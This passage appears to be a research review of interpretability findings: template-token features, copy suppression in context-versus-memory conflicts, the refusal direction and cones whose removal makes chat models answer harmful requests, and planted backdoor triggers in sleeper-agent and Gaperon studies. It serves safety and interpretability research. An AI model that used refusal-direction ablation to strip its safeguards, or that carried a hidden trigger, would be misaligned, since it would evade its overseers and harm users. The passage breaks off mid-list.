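Many features that seem to detect a format are active on newlines, punctuation or chat template tokens. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes a template in which the prompt ends with a marker that opens the assistant's turn. The model produces the first token of its answer at the marker's last token.

Such tokens are convenient places to store information about the whole prompt. Attention only looks back, so the tokens just after a request are the first that can combine all of it. They also appear in the same place in every chat, so later attention heads can learn where to find them. *Nugget* (2023) suggests a further reason, that predicting where a segment ends requires understanding the text before it. Its system learned to compress a text by keeping the vectors of only some tokens, mostly punctuation and other delimiters. Frequency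 alone doesn't explain these choices, because "the" made up 5.2% of the text but only 0.7% of the tokens chosen.

Newlines can hold very specific information. When Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote a rhyming couplet, Lindsey and colleagues found features for the planned rhyme "rabbit" on the newline before the second line. Steering these features changed the rhyme only when the researchers steered them at that newline. "Harmful request" features are also often active on the newlines between a user's message and the model's answer.

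Minor words and punctuation also affect a model's performance. Razzhigaev, Mikhalchuk and colleagues (2025) found in *LLM-Microscope* that removing commas, articles and other common words lowered scores on a knowledge test and a long-document test, even when they removed only tokens that seemed irrelevant.

Some models depend on punctuation more than others. In *Punctuation and Predicates in Language Models*, Chauhan, Chaudhary and colleagues (2025) trained three models on short logic puzzles. They then zeroed either the activations of full stops and question marks or all the other activations. Punctuation was both necessary and sufficient for the right answer in 5 of GPT-2's 12 layers, 1 of DeepSeek's 24 and none of Gemma's. Even the GPT-2 result may be partly due to position, because the puzzles end in a question mark and a model normally answers from the last token.

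Copying the state of a full stop from one puzzle into another is a more direct test. In GPT-2 and DeepSeek, this sometimes made the model answer as if it had read the first sentence of the puzzle the state came from, and the effect was largest at layer 4. In Gemma, it had almost no effect.

A feature on a template token may hold a summary of the request, with the format determining only where the model keeps that summary. Such a feature can easily be mistaken for a format module, because it is active in every chat and never in plain text, and removing it damages how the model behaves in chats. Comparing a chat model with its base model does not rule out this mistake either. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, trained a shared dictionary on both versions of Gemma 2 2B. The standard method wrongly labelled many features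 as unique to the chat model. A corrected method still found chat-specific features, such as ones for false information, personal questions and several kinds of refusal. These features depend on chat training but represent what the user said.

Activation patching can separate the two possibilities. A researcher could ask for the capital of Australia in one conversation and the capital of France in another, using the same chat template, then copy the state of the marker that opens the assistant's turn from the first conversation into the second. The format is identical in both, so if the model now answers "Canberra", the marker's state contained information about the question. To test for a format signal, the researcher would keep the question about Australia and copy the marker's state from a multiple-choice version into a plain one. A format signal should then push the model towards answering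 with a letter, even though the plain prompt contains no options.

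## When the prompt contradicts what the model learned

Unlike a multiple-choice template, which changes only the form of an answer, a false statement in the prompt can change which answer is right. The model can either repeat the statement or give the answer it learned in training, and which it should do depends on what the user wants. In the slides for *Towards a Causal Mechanistic Understanding of Language Models*, Jin and Harrasse give an example from a contest to find tasks on which larger models do worse: "Redefine pi as 500. Q: What is the first digit of pi?" The user wants 5, but a model that has strongly memorized pi may answer 3.

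### Copying and recall in GPT-2

Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Competition of Mechanisms*, looked for the parts of the model that settle such conflicts. They used 10,000 prompts like "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by". GPT-2 Small gave the false answer in the prompt 96% of the time.

To measure what each attention head contributes, the researchers took its output at the last token and applied the matrix that normally turns the model's final vector into logits. They then calculated

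*balance* = logit the head adds to the false answer − logit it adds to the true answer

Heads with a large positive balance favour copying from the prompt. The main ones were L9H6 (head 6 in layer 9), L9H9, L10H0 and L10H10. Two heads, L10H7 and L11H10, had large negative balances and supplied about 70% of the network's total push towards the true answer.

Like the copying heads, these two heads attend mostly to the false answer, "Google". Each lowers the logit of "Google" by about 1.1 and does little to raise that of "Apple", so they do not seem to retrieve the fact. When Ortu and colleagues increased these heads' attention to the false answer fivefold, GPT-2 gave the true answer 50% of the time instead of 4%. The same change to three heads in Pythia-6.9B, a larger open model, raised its rate of true answers from 30% to 50%.

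The logits of both the true and the false answer rose through the layers of GPT-2. This suggests that the model still retrieves the true answer from memory, but the false statement outweighs it at the output. However, many of the prompts also contain the true answer, as in "Microsoft Office 2007", so some of the apparent recall may be copying from the prompt.

### Suppressing copies, true or false

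McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2023), in *Copy Suppression*, had already studied L10H7 on ordinary web text, where it has a more general job:

1. Earlier parts of the model predict a word that has already appeared. After "All's fair in love and", for example, they predict "love".
2. L10H7 attends back to the earlier "love".
3. It lowers the logit of "love", which makes it easier for "war" to win.

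Removing everything the head does except this preserved 76.9% of its effect on the model's predictions. None of the three steps depends on whether the copied word is true.

Campregher, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing Facts or just Copies?*, made the first sentence of each prompt true to test whether the fact-favouring heads target falsehoods. If so, strengthening the heads should not have lowered the rate of true answers. But GPT-2's rate fell below 90% when they multiplied the heads' attention by 5, and below 70% when they multiplied it by 10. Pythia's rate also fell below 70% at 10, usually because it continued with "the" or "also". The heads therefore suppress copying in general.

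Suppressing the false answer also doesn't necessarily make the model give the true one. Campregher and colleagues separated out the 62% of GPT-2 prompts in which the subject contains the true answer. With the heads strengthened tenfold, GPT-2 gave the true answer on 71% of these prompts but only 23% of the rest. On 45% of the rest, it gave neither answer.

The word "Redefine" contributes little to the copying. In *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025) replaced it with words such as "Verify" and "Review", and GPT-2 still gave the true answer only 2–6% of the time. When they turned the second sentence into a question ("What company developed iPhone? Answer:"), the rate rose to 50% without any change to the network. The repeated sentence apparently triggers most of the copying, rather than an instruction to accept a new fact.

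The two heads are also less representative than they first seemed. In Llama 3.1 8B, Dotsinski and colleagues found only one strong copying head. Switching it off, or strengthening the two heads that most favour the true answer, raised the rate of true answers only from 15% to 22%. The mechanism may be distributed across more heads in Llama, or the method may have missed the heads that matter. In Pythia, the heads' roles depend on the subject. One head favours the false answer when the answer is a place and the true answer when it is a language. Its average balance is therefore close to zero, and a search based on averages would miss it.

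### Forbidding the right answer

A prompt can also override a memory without offering another answer. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Forbidden Facts*, told Llama 2 chat models to complete "The Golden Gate Bridge is in the state of" truthfully in one word, but never to say a particular word, such as "California". Forbidding the right answer reduced its odds by a factor of more than 1,000 compared with forbidding a wrong one.

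The 7-billion-parameter model's final vector at the last token is a sum of 1,057 contributions: 1,024 from attention heads, 32 from MLP blocks and one from the token's vector before the first layer. The researchers ran the model with an irrelevant word forbidden, then replaced these contributions one after another with those from a run in which the right answer was forbidden. Replacing 35 of them, from 28 heads and 7 MLP blocks, was enough to reproduce the full suppression of the right answer. The 13- and 70-billion-parameter models needed 36 and 34 replacements, respectively.

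The 35 components are a small share of the network, but they do not work as a unit with one rule. The strongest head reduces the odds of the right answer by a factor of only about 2.3. It directs 57% of its attention to the forbidden word, while another of the top 12 heads directs only 0.04% there. Compared with this second head, a head outside the group attends more to the forbidden word and tends more strongly to suppress whatever it attends to.

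Some of the heads also rely on faulty cues. With only "floor" forbidden, the model answered "California" with 96.3% probability. When the researchers described the assistant as "from California" in the instructions, the suppressing heads attended to "California". Its probability fell to 17.7%, and "San Francisco" became the top answer. Undoing the change in just the strongest head restored "California" to first place, at 37.3%.

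The results fit a collection of general suppressing heads better than a single override module for forbidden words. Such a module would detect the prohibition and act only on the word it names, but the heads that act on forbidden words can also act on a word that nobody has forbidden. They attend to a forbidden word more when it is the right answer, which resembles copy suppression.

This conclusion has two limits. The experiment replaced only each component's direct contribution to the output, so it could not find an earlier component that detects the prohibition and passes that information on. The researchers suggest that whole heads and MLP blocks may be the wrong units, in which case a simpler mechanism could exist along directions that cut across them.

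### A suppressing head at three model sizes

Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied suppression in the indirect-object task, where the model has to avoid the repeated name ("John") and choose the other ("Mary"). Their paper, *Copying Before Suppression*, used Pythia models with 160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters. In each model, they replaced every head in turn with its average output and selected the head whose replacement most weakened the preference for the right name.

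| Model | Logit difference, intact | Logit difference, head replaced | Accuracy, head replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 3.790 | 1.131 | 0.777 |
| 410M | 3.093 | 1.337 | 0.900 |
| 1B | 3.226 | 1.634 | 0.993 |

The preference falls by 70%, 57% and 49%, but the models still usually choose the right name. Accuracy measures only how often the right name has the higher logit, so a sentence in which its lead drops from 3.2 to 1.6 still counts as correct. A researcher who measured only accuracy in the largest model would conclude that the head hardly matters.

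The drop is large partly because the head was chosen for having the largest one. Earlier training steps provide better evidence. After 2,000 of its 143,000 training steps, the smallest model chose the right name only 31.7% of the time, worse than guessing. Heads that copy the repeated name were already active, while the head that would later do the suppressing directed less than 1% of its attention to that name.

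Dahiya and Blondin then gave this head its final weights and left the rest of the early model unchanged, which raised accuracy to 68.7%. Across the three sizes, the transplant closed 35%, 68% and 41% of the gap in logit difference between the early and final models, while transplanting eight randomly chosen heads closed at most 11%. In the 410M model, also transplanting eight heads that promote the right name raised the share of the gap closed from 68% to 88%. One head can therefore do much of the suppressing, but the final behaviour also depends on parts that promote the right answer.

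### How other parts compensate

When a behaviour persists after an ablation, the remaining parts may have contributed just as much before it, or they may contribute more because the ablated part is gone. Researchers call the second possibility self-repair, and the Name Mover heads in GPT-2 Small are the best-known case. Dahiya and Blondin did not measure which happened in Pythia.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu et al., 2026) reports that eight backup heads make up for most of the loss when researchers ablate the three Name Movers. Ablating the Name Movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

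At least two processes contribute to this self-repair. McDougall and colleagues found that the backups attend less to a name when the Name Movers have already copied it, so without the Name Movers they attend to it more and copy it themselves. The second process is copy suppression. L10H7 and L11H10 normally reduce the score of the name the Name Movers have copied, and they reduce it less when nothing has copied it. Copy suppression accounted for 39% of the self-repair.

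Suppose the Name Movers add 3 to the logit difference, a suppressing head cancels half of that, and the rest of the model adds 1:

3 − 1.5 + 1 = 2.5

Removing the Name Movers also stops the suppression, which leaves a total of 1. The measured loss is 1.5, half of the Name Movers' direct contribution. If backup heads then add 1, the total is 2 and the measured loss is only 0.5.

Self-repair therefore makes an ablated part look less important than it is. It also hides the backups, because removing a backup from the intact model may change nothing. Gong and colleagues look for backups by comparing two ablations of each head:

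*growth* = effect of removing the head after the main heads are gone − effect of removing it from the intact model

Backups have high growth, and heads that are irrelevant in both conditions have none. This measure ranked a randomly chosen backup above a randomly chosen other head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best method that used only the intact model. Ablating the main heads while holding the backups at their original outputs sharply reduced the logit difference, which confirmed that the backups had been supporting the behaviour.

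"Backup" suggests a spare part that switches on in an emergency. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that the compensating parts respond in the same way all the time. They studied true-or-false judgements in four chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. In each model, one or two neurons carried just over half of the effect on the answer. The researchers varied the signal in those neurons by degrees and measured how much other parts contributed:

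*contribution* = *own* + *γλ*

Here *λ* is 1 when the main neurons have their normal activation, 0 when they don't favour either answer, and −1 when they have the activation from a matching statement with the opposite answer. A negative *γ* means the part works against the main signal. This formula gives a straight line, whereas a spare part that switches on would contribute a constant amount until the signal fell below some level.

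Of 81 neurons and other directions that the main neurons could affect, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of *λ* were also fairly good at predicting the contributions at two values in between. The researchers had chosen parts linked to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportions may not hold for the whole network.

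A part that follows this formula can still look dormant. If *own* is 1 and *γ* is −1, the part contributes 0 in the intact model and 1 when the main signal is gone. A single ablation cannot distinguish it from a true spare, because the two differ only at intermediate levels of the main signal. In GPT-2 Small, seven of the ten heads that the intervention could reach in the indirect-object circuit followed a line with a negative slope.

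Backup and reduced copy suppression can occur in the same model. *When Bigger Becomes Brittle* (2026) describes removing, one at a time, ten heads in Pythia-410M that retrieve information from the prompt. As more heads were removed, the backup response grew and copy suppression fell almost to zero.

### Prompt and memory in larger models

Newer models do not always follow a prompt that contradicts what they learned, and how often they do depends partly on the fact. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (2026) reports that when five models could draw on either their learned answer or a text contradicting it, they followed the text less often for better-established facts. Llama's rate fell from 85% for the least certain facts to 54% for the most certain.

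*To Copy or Not to Copy* (2026) describes one vector that shifts a model between recall and copying across 27 kinds of fact. Turning recall into copying took 3 times the vector, while turning copying into recall took 30 times the vector in the opposite direction. Being able to steer a model with this vector doesn't show that the model normally uses it, so the vector isn't necessarily the gate in the formula for defaults and overrides. The heads involved may not have fixed roles, since *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) cites experiments in which "context heads" and "memory heads" switched roles after a slight change in the degree of conflict.

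Shih, Winnicki and Cao (2026), in *How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?*, tested whether models use such a direction without being steered. They varied how much authority a false claim had, from "The grass is definitely purple" to "There is an unverified rumor that the grass is purple". In Qwen2.5-7B, Llama-3.1-8B and OLMo-2-7B, they computed the average difference in activations between high- and low-authority prompts when the claim was true. They then swapped only the activations' components along this direction between paired prompts with a false claim, at eight layers.

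The exchange made the models follow the weak claim more often and the strong claim less often. The two changes added up to 68% of the normal difference between the claims in Qwen, 56% in Llama and 30% in OLMo. Random directions had almost no effect. Completely reversing the effect of authority would have given 200%, so each change was on average about a third of the full effect in Qwen and less in the other two.

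Adding three more directions raised the average in Qwen from 33% to 84% on new facts. But directions built from shuffled authority labels often did at least as well, so the extra directions affect the choice but are not specific to authority.

The authority direction also depends on the kind of fact. On questions about what objects are made of, directions learned from those questions closed 57% of the gap, while directions learned from questions about colour closed only 9%. However, Shih and colleagues closed 68% by taking the positions from colour prompts and inserting them along the directions for materials. High and low authority seem to have similar values in both tasks, but the model uses different directions for them. A single direction is therefore unlikely to be a general switch between prompt and memory.

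A direction can detect authority on a new task without having much influence on the model's answers. Directions learned from facts about US states separated high- from low-authority prompts about countries almost perfectly, but swapping the prompts' positions along those directions at any one layer barely changed which source the model followed. On the colour questions, single-layer swaps also had less effect than repeated ones, so this test may understate the directions' influence across the whole network.

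## Refusal as a learned override

A chat model that refuses a harmful request could often have answered it, but its developers trained it not to. In the formula for defaults and overrides, answering is the default, refusing is the override, and the harm in the request is the trigger. Refusal for lack of knowledge is different, because the model has no good answer to withhold. Refusals are easy to count because most contain stock phrases such as "I cannot", but counting these phrases measures wording, which may not reflect whether the model withheld an answer.

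### From one direction to a cone

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso et al., 2024) compared activations on harmful and harmless requests in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. In each model, the researchers found one direction that was necessary and sufficient for refusal. Removing it made the models answer harmful requests that they normally refuse, and adding it made them refuse harmless requests. For example, with the direction added, Gemma 7B declined to list the health benefits of yoga because the information could be "dangerous and potentially harmful". Removing the direction had little effect on most tests of general ability.

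The experiment found a direction that acts as a narrow point through which the computation passes, but it did not identify the components that carry out the computation. Dozens of heads and MLP blocks could write along that direction, and dozens more could respond to it. The experiment also left open whether other directions would work as well.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, searched for directions with two properties. Adding more of the direction had to make refusals steadily more likely, and removing it had to stop refusals without changing the responses to harmless requests. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, they found whole cones of such directions. A cone contains every combination

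*r* = *λ*₁*b*₁ + *λ*₂*b*₂ + … + *λ*ₙ*b*ₙ

in which no *λ* is negative and at least one is above zero. The *b* directions are at right angles to one another. The cones had up to five dimensions, although the weakest directions in a cone became less effective as the number of dimensions grew, especially in small models.

The search also found directions more specific to refusal than averaging did. In Qwen 2.5 14B, removing the average-difference direction lowered the model's score on a truthfulness test from 70.8 to 63.3, while removing a direction found by the search lowered it only to 67.9. Part of the average-difference direction therefore affected something other than refusal.

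A cone with several dimensions doesn't have to mean several mechanisms. Suppose a later layer starts a refusal whenever the activation's component along a direction *r* is above 0.6, and that harmful requests produce a component of 1. Let *s* be a direction at right angles to *r* that has no effect on refusals and along which these requests have no component. Then take

*v*₁ = (*r* + *s*)/√2  *v*₂ = (*r* − *s*)/√2

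These two directions are also at right angles. Adding either one increases the component along *r*, and removing either one halves it to 0.5, which stops the refusal. The same is true of every direction between them, so this model has a two-dimensional cone but only one mechanism.

Wollschläger and colleagues showed that refusal directions at right angles are not necessarily independent, since removing one weakened another in later layers. They then searched for independent directions, where removing either one leaves the strength of the other unchanged throughout the network, and found several, each less effective than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together had a larger effect, and the researchers conclude that distinct mechanisms drive refusal. But the invented model would behave in much the same way, because removing *v*₁ leaves the component along *v*₂ unchanged and removing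 both has more effect than removing one. The independent directions may therefore be separate inputs to a single mechanism. The researchers acknowledge that they optimised all the directions for the same target responses, which may have kept the search from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

### Harm and refusal as separate signals

A direction that separates refused requests from answered ones could represent harmfulness, the decision to refuse, or both. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) distinguished these possibilities using harmful requests that models answered and harmless requests that they refused. At the last token of the request, the activations tended to cluster by whether the request was harmful. At the last token of the whole prompt, after the template tokens that follow the request, they clustered by whether the model would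 refuse.

Adding either the harm direction or the refusal direction makes a model refuse harmless requests. To tell their effects apart, the researchers appended a question to each request, asking whether the request could cause harm, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". For harmless requests, adding the harm direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction generally left it at "No".

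In an online discussion of *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, a reader objected that answering "No" is not a refusal, so the refusal direction had failed to produce one in this test. Zhao replied that the direction seems to prompt words that express refusal, and that the choice of words depends on the context. If this is right, the direction is closely tied to the output's wording and may not represent a decision to decline.

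The evidence for the harm direction is also stronger in some models than in others. Reblitz-Richardson (2026), in *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows*, found that steering along it reversed 33% of judgements in Qwen2.5-14B. In Llama-3.1-8B, steering seemed to reverse 23%, but the effect disappeared in a stricter test where the steering vector and a random control vector were the same size.

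A multilingual model separates the two signals more sharply. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (Kompella and Mahajan, 2026) studied Sarvam-30B, a mixture-of-experts model that writes out its reasoning before it answers, using the same requests in English and five Indian languages. In the middle of the network, the English harm direction had an average cosine similarity of 0.90 to those of the other languages. But the change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly at right angles to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine similarity of at most 0.10. This change was much larger in the last layers than in the middle ones.

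Directions at right angles can still be causally connected, because later layers can turn one signal into the other. When the researchers added the harm direction at every step of the response, Sarvam refused 65% of the harmful requests it would otherwise have answered, but only 4% of harmless ones. A random direction of the same size produced refusals about 13% of the time. Adding the harm direction in a single pass had no lasting effect, which suggests the refusal develops as the model writes. This may depend on the written reasoning, and the researchers did not test it in a second reasoning model.

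### What later training adds

Some of the mechanism for refusal could exist before chat training. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (2025) notes that base models already refuse some harmful requests, so researchers can extract a refusal direction from them. But this direction has limited effect when transferred to the chat-trained model.

Reblitz-Richardson followed the change in OLMo-3, which has public checkpoints from throughout its training. The base model's refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to the chat model's. Comparable unrelated directions rarely exceed 0.07, but the similarity did not rise during the last part of pretraining. Directions for moral content changed much less. They formed during pretraining, and chat training rotated them once, by about 40 degrees. In OLMo-3, refusal of harmful requests therefore seems to come mostly from chat training, whereas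 the recognition signals in Gemma and the Assistant Axis build on something already in the base model.

Training could create a new direction by redirecting the output of existing parts, without building new ones. *SafeEvo* (2026) proposes that base models may already contain a small, complete refusal circuit. Different training methods may also produce different circuits. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) compared three methods in each of three models and found that training on written reasons for safety decisions consistently produced a distinct kind of refusal computation. A circuit found in one chat model is therefore weak evidence about another, even when both refuse the same requests.

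### The parts that write a refusal

Reblitz-Richardson removed the refusal direction from three models to see whether this also affected their moral judgement, measured with 48 scenarios:

| Model | Refusals, intact | Refusals, direction removed | Moral judgement, intact | Moral judgement, direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-3-7B | 57.5% | 0% | 75% | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 100% | 0% | 87.5% | 81.2% |
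| Llama-3.1-8B | 90% | 47.5% | 75% | 60.4% |

In OLMo and Qwen, the direction was necessary for refusal and fairly specific to it. In Llama, it was neither fully necessary nor specific. Removing random directions in Llama left moral judgement at about 75%. A patching experiment suggests why the models differ. In OLMo, copying only the moral content from one request into a matched one reproduced 66% of the full patch's effect on moral judgement but only 24% of its effect on refusal. In Llama, the figures were 79% and 85%. Refusal appears to depend on much of the same information as moral judgement in Llama, but on a narrower signal of harm in OLMo.

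No single direction accounts for refusal in GPT-OSS-20B, an open reasoning model from OpenAI. Removing a direction taken from the end of the prompt reversed only 4% of refusals, and removing one taken from the end of the model's reasoning reversed none. Removing a third direction, averaged over the reasoning, stopped 88% of refusals, but only because the model produced incoherent text. The decision can change while the model reasons. When the researcher began the model's reasoning with an argument that a harmless request was harmful, the model refused in all seven cases tested.

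Even where one direction is enough, many parts contribute to it. In OLMo, the attention head with the largest refusal-specific contribution supplied 11.7% of the heads' total. The top ten supplied 45%, and it took 67 heads to reach 80%. MLP blocks supplied 38% of everything written at the point of decision. *Component and Dimension Sparsity in Transformer Refusal Mechanisms* (2026) calls the mechanism sparse because 28–48% of upstream components are enough for 88–101% of the effect of steering. But a circuit that includes more than a quarter of the candidate components is much larger than the circuits researchers have found for simple tasks.

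Some components also work against refusal. Kompella and Mahajan found that in the last layer of Sarvam-30B, the block of experts pushed towards refusal, while attention pushed against it almost as strongly. Halving the attention block's output made the model refuse 54% of the harmful requests it would otherwise have answered, with little loss of fluency. Editing the individual attention heads that seemed responsible had no effect. A second mixture-of-experts model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar pair of opposing blocks but in different layers.

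The search for a small circuit can also fail. In *Analysing the Refusal Circuit in Gemma 2b IT*, Tan used three pairs of requests that differed in one word, such as asking for a manual for assembling a bomb or for assembling a table. Patching individual blocks had almost no effect, partly because other parts of the model compensated. Eight of the 48 attention heads in the middle layers accounted for about 90% of the measured preference for refusing. But these heads did not seem to affect refusal on more varied requests, so they may matter only for that sentence pattern. Tan calls the result largely negative and doubts that a crisp refusal circuit exists. Three pairs of prompts are too few to settle that question, but they do show that a circuit found with a narrow test may not explain refusal more generally.

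### A gate and its amplifiers

In *How Alignment Routes*, Frank (2026) proposes a structure between a single switch and a diffuse network. After earlier layers detect sensitive content, an attention head in the middle layers, called the gate, starts a refusal signal, and later heads, called amplifiers, strengthen it. Frank tested harmful requests and topics that Chinese models censor, pairing each with a similar harmless prompt.

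In Qwen3-8B, the proposed gate is head 17 in layer 17. It attends to the sensitive word when the prompt contains one and to punctuation in the harmless version, whereas the amplifiers attend mostly to formatting. The gate supplies less than 1% of the direct push towards refusal at the output, so a search for the largest contributors would miss it. It ranked 292nd of 1,152 heads on 120 pairs of prompts.

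Frank measured necessity and sufficiency by swapping a head's activations between a sensitive prompt and its harmless match. The scores are percentages of the gap between the two prompts in how readily the model would continue with the harmless prompt's answer. Frank then removed the gate and measured the later heads' direct contributions to refusal:

| Model | Gate's necessity | Gate's sufficiency | Later heads weakened by removing the gate |
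|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 1.13% | 0.34% | 5 of 6 |
| Phi-4-mini | 3.37% | 3.31% | 3 of 5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 8.45% | 1.34% | 2 of 3 |

The last column is good evidence that the heads are connected in the proposed order, since removing an unrelated head should not weaken most of the later ones. The other columns show that the gate controls little of the outcome. If the gate determined whether the model answers or refuses, its necessity would be close to 100%. In Qwen, its necessity is 1.13%, which is reliably above chance, but other parts account for nearly all of the gap.

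Results for whole responses are similar. Phi refused 33 of 33 harmful requests when intact and 32 of 33 without its gate. Switching off ten heads spread across several layers reduced refusals to 8 of 33. In Gemma, a larger intervention on groups of heads prevented only one of 30 refusals. Other heads may compensate for the gate's removal and hide some of its importance, but if they can replace it so easily, the gate does not control refusal alone.

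The choice of the gate is also uncertain. Frank ran the swaps on only ten heads in Qwen, chosen from an earlier ranking, so a stronger gate could exist among the others. With more prompts, the top three heads in that ranking stayed the same, but about half of those ranked 7th to 20th changed. Frank also screened nine other models, with 2 to 72 billion parameters, using a shorter procedure that did not test later heads. The best candidates had a necessity of 1.0–4.7%. These results show where a gate might be in the nine models, but not that the models share the structure.

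In all four pairs of a smaller and a larger model from the same generation, the strongest effect from intervening on a single head was also weaker in the larger model. This is consistent with refusal being spread over more heads as models grow, but larger models may also just have more ways to compensate for the intervention.

The best evidence that the gate can start a refusal comes from requests written in a cipher. The models mostly treated these as puzzles, and the gate had much less effect than on plain text. When Frank set Phi's gate to its activation for the plain-text version, an automatic scorer counted 58 of 120 responses as refusals, compared with none before. So in Phi, the state of one head can sometimes trigger the override when the normal trigger is disguised. The same experiment in Qwen produced no refusals, but the scorer had found refusals in only 9 of 120 responses to the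 plain prompts, so an effect would have been hard to see.

### Harm pressure on attention

A model can also withhold an answer without declining. Researchers at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku 129 two-option multiple-choice questions, and it answered all of them correctly. When they put a statement of harmful intent before each question, accuracy fell to 48.1%. The base model still got every question right, so later training must have produced this behaviour or caused an existing mechanism to apply here.

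With two options, 48.1% is about what guessing would give. A model that identified the right answer and then deliberately chose the other would score near zero. The internal evidence also points to interference. The model's "correct answer" feature was still more active on the right option in 93% of cases, but the heads that normally attend to that option and copy its letter often attended to the wrong one.

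The cause was mainly one feature, which is active when the model declines a harmful request and offers an alternative. In the heads that select an answer, this "refuse and redirect" feature interacts with features that mark harmful phrases and lowers the attention those phrases receive. It hardly interacts directly with the "correct answer" feature. The right option loses attention because it contains the harmful information.

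An invented example shows how this can reverse the choice. Suppose a head's attention score for an option is its support as an answer minus a penalty for harm:

right option: 4 − 3 = 1

wrong option: 2 − 0.5 = 1.5

The head attends more to the wrong option, although the right one still has more support as an answer. Removing the penalties would restore the scores to 4 for the right option and 2 for the wrong one. Raising the wrong option's penalty to 3 would also make the right option win, by 1 to −1.

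In Claude, suppressing the "refuse and redirect" feature restored accuracy to 93%, and making the wrong option look more harmful restored it to 81%. Suppressing the main harm feature on the right option did not work consistently. The researchers suggest that many features across many layers may help detect harm, while the signal that acts on attention is more concentrated.

The refusal override is closer to a small gate over shared machinery than anything in the experiments on individual heads. It disrupts the heads the model uses for ordinary multiple-choice questions before they retrieve the answer's letter. The same feature seems to reduce attention to medical symptoms when the model refers a user to a doctor, and to parts of a request for a fake invoice. But Anthropic calls these findings preliminary, and the main experiment covers one model and one format.

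### One override or several?

*C-ΔΘ* (2026) compared refusal circuits for five categories of harm and found an average overlap of 0.571, with every pair between 0.540 and 0.609. It concludes that most of the circuit is shared, which would count against a separate override for each kind of harmful request. However, it used EAP-IG to find the circuits, and in Li and Subramani's experiments that method gave component circuits for unrelated tasks an average overlap of 0.56. The figures aren't directly comparable because the two studies divide up the models differently, but the result still needs a comparison with tasks unrelated to refusal.

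Steering gives better evidence that different kinds of refusal share a mechanism. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) extracted directions for 11 sets of refusals, including those for safety, lack of ability and unclear requests. The directions differed, with those for similar reasons closer together, but steering along any of them produced the same trade-off between refusing harmful requests and wrongly refusing harmless ones. Sparse autoencoders suggested that the refusals share a core of features, while other features shape the style of each kind. Zhao's results fit this, since the harm directions varied more between categories of risk than the refusal directions did.

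*Refusal Register is Causally Steerable* (2026) reaches the opposite conclusion. It describes two sets of features in Gemma-2-9B. Activating the first, a content-safety set, on ordinary prompts led to warnings about unsafe content, and activating the second led the model to deflect the question by talking about itself. Ablating the sets in layer 20 affected different kinds of refusal, and the separation persisted into later layers. The paper therefore considers two separate circuits more likely than two recognisers that feed a shared circuit. In layer 31, though, ablating the content-safety set also affected the other kind of refusal and changed the wording of refusals from "I cannot" to impersonal warnings. The two circuits may be separate for much of the network but share the parts that put a refusal into words.

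Shared machinery under gates is the best fit overall, but the gates are larger than that hypothesis predicts. Different recognisers of harm seem to feed a common computation that produces refusals, and in Claude the override works through heads that also have another everyday function. Separate modules fit poorly, because refusal in Llama cannot be removed without harming moral judgement, and no small group of heads has been found responsible for refusal across varied requests. The distributed hypothesis describes the writing of a refusal well in OLMo, and perhaps the whole process in GPT-OSS. It accounts less well for the single feature in Claude that explains most of the lost accuracy, and for the models in which removing one direction stops refusals and leaves most other abilities intact.

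## Planted triggers and the circuits they use

Researchers who study refusal have to work out which properties of a request set it off. They can avoid this problem by training a model to respond to a trigger they choose. Such a model has a backdoor, meaning it behaves normally until the trigger appears in the prompt. Because the researchers know the trigger, its effect and the model's normal behaviour, they can compare prompts that differ only in whether they contain the real trigger or a fake one. If trigger-specific circuits exist, they should be easiest to find in these models.

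Much of the safety interest in backdoors goes back to *Sleeper Agents* (2024), in which Evan Hubinger and colleagues trained hidden behaviours into models and found that these behaviours could survive standard safety training. A developer who cannot train such a behaviour away might try to remove its circuit instead, but this only works well if the circuit does little else.

A planted trigger can use a dedicated circuit. The Hacker News' *Microsoft Researchers Show AI Agents Can Be Backdoored* (2026) reports that editing as few as six neurons can plant a backdoor. Microsoft's own account, by Melfi (2026) in *Lazare, veni foras*, calls the neurons "dormant" in its title. But someone wrote that backdoor into the network by hand, so it doesn't show what training would produce.

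### English that turns into French

The most detailed evidence about trained triggers comes from Gaperon, a family of English–French models with 1, 8 and 24 billion parameters. Their developers planted two harmless triggers in the pretraining data. After the words "Nocturnus Aurorum Magnificat", the models continue an English text in French, and after another three-word Latin phrase they continue it in German. The French trigger works about 99% of the time in the 8-billion-parameter model.

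In a network with a planted trigger, some parts detect the phrase, some carry the result forward, and some produce the effect. Each of these three stages could use dedicated parts or parts that also do other jobs. A strictly trigger-specific circuit would use dedicated parts at every stage, while a backdoor with a dedicated detector and a shared final stage would fit the hypothesis that small gates control shared machinery.

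Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits*, asked whether the triggers work through the same attention heads as ordinary French and German. They made two lists of heads:

- For the trigger heads, they ran each model on English passages followed by a fake Latin trigger. They replaced one head's output at a time with its average output after the real trigger, and measured how much this raised the probability of the first token of a French or German continuation.
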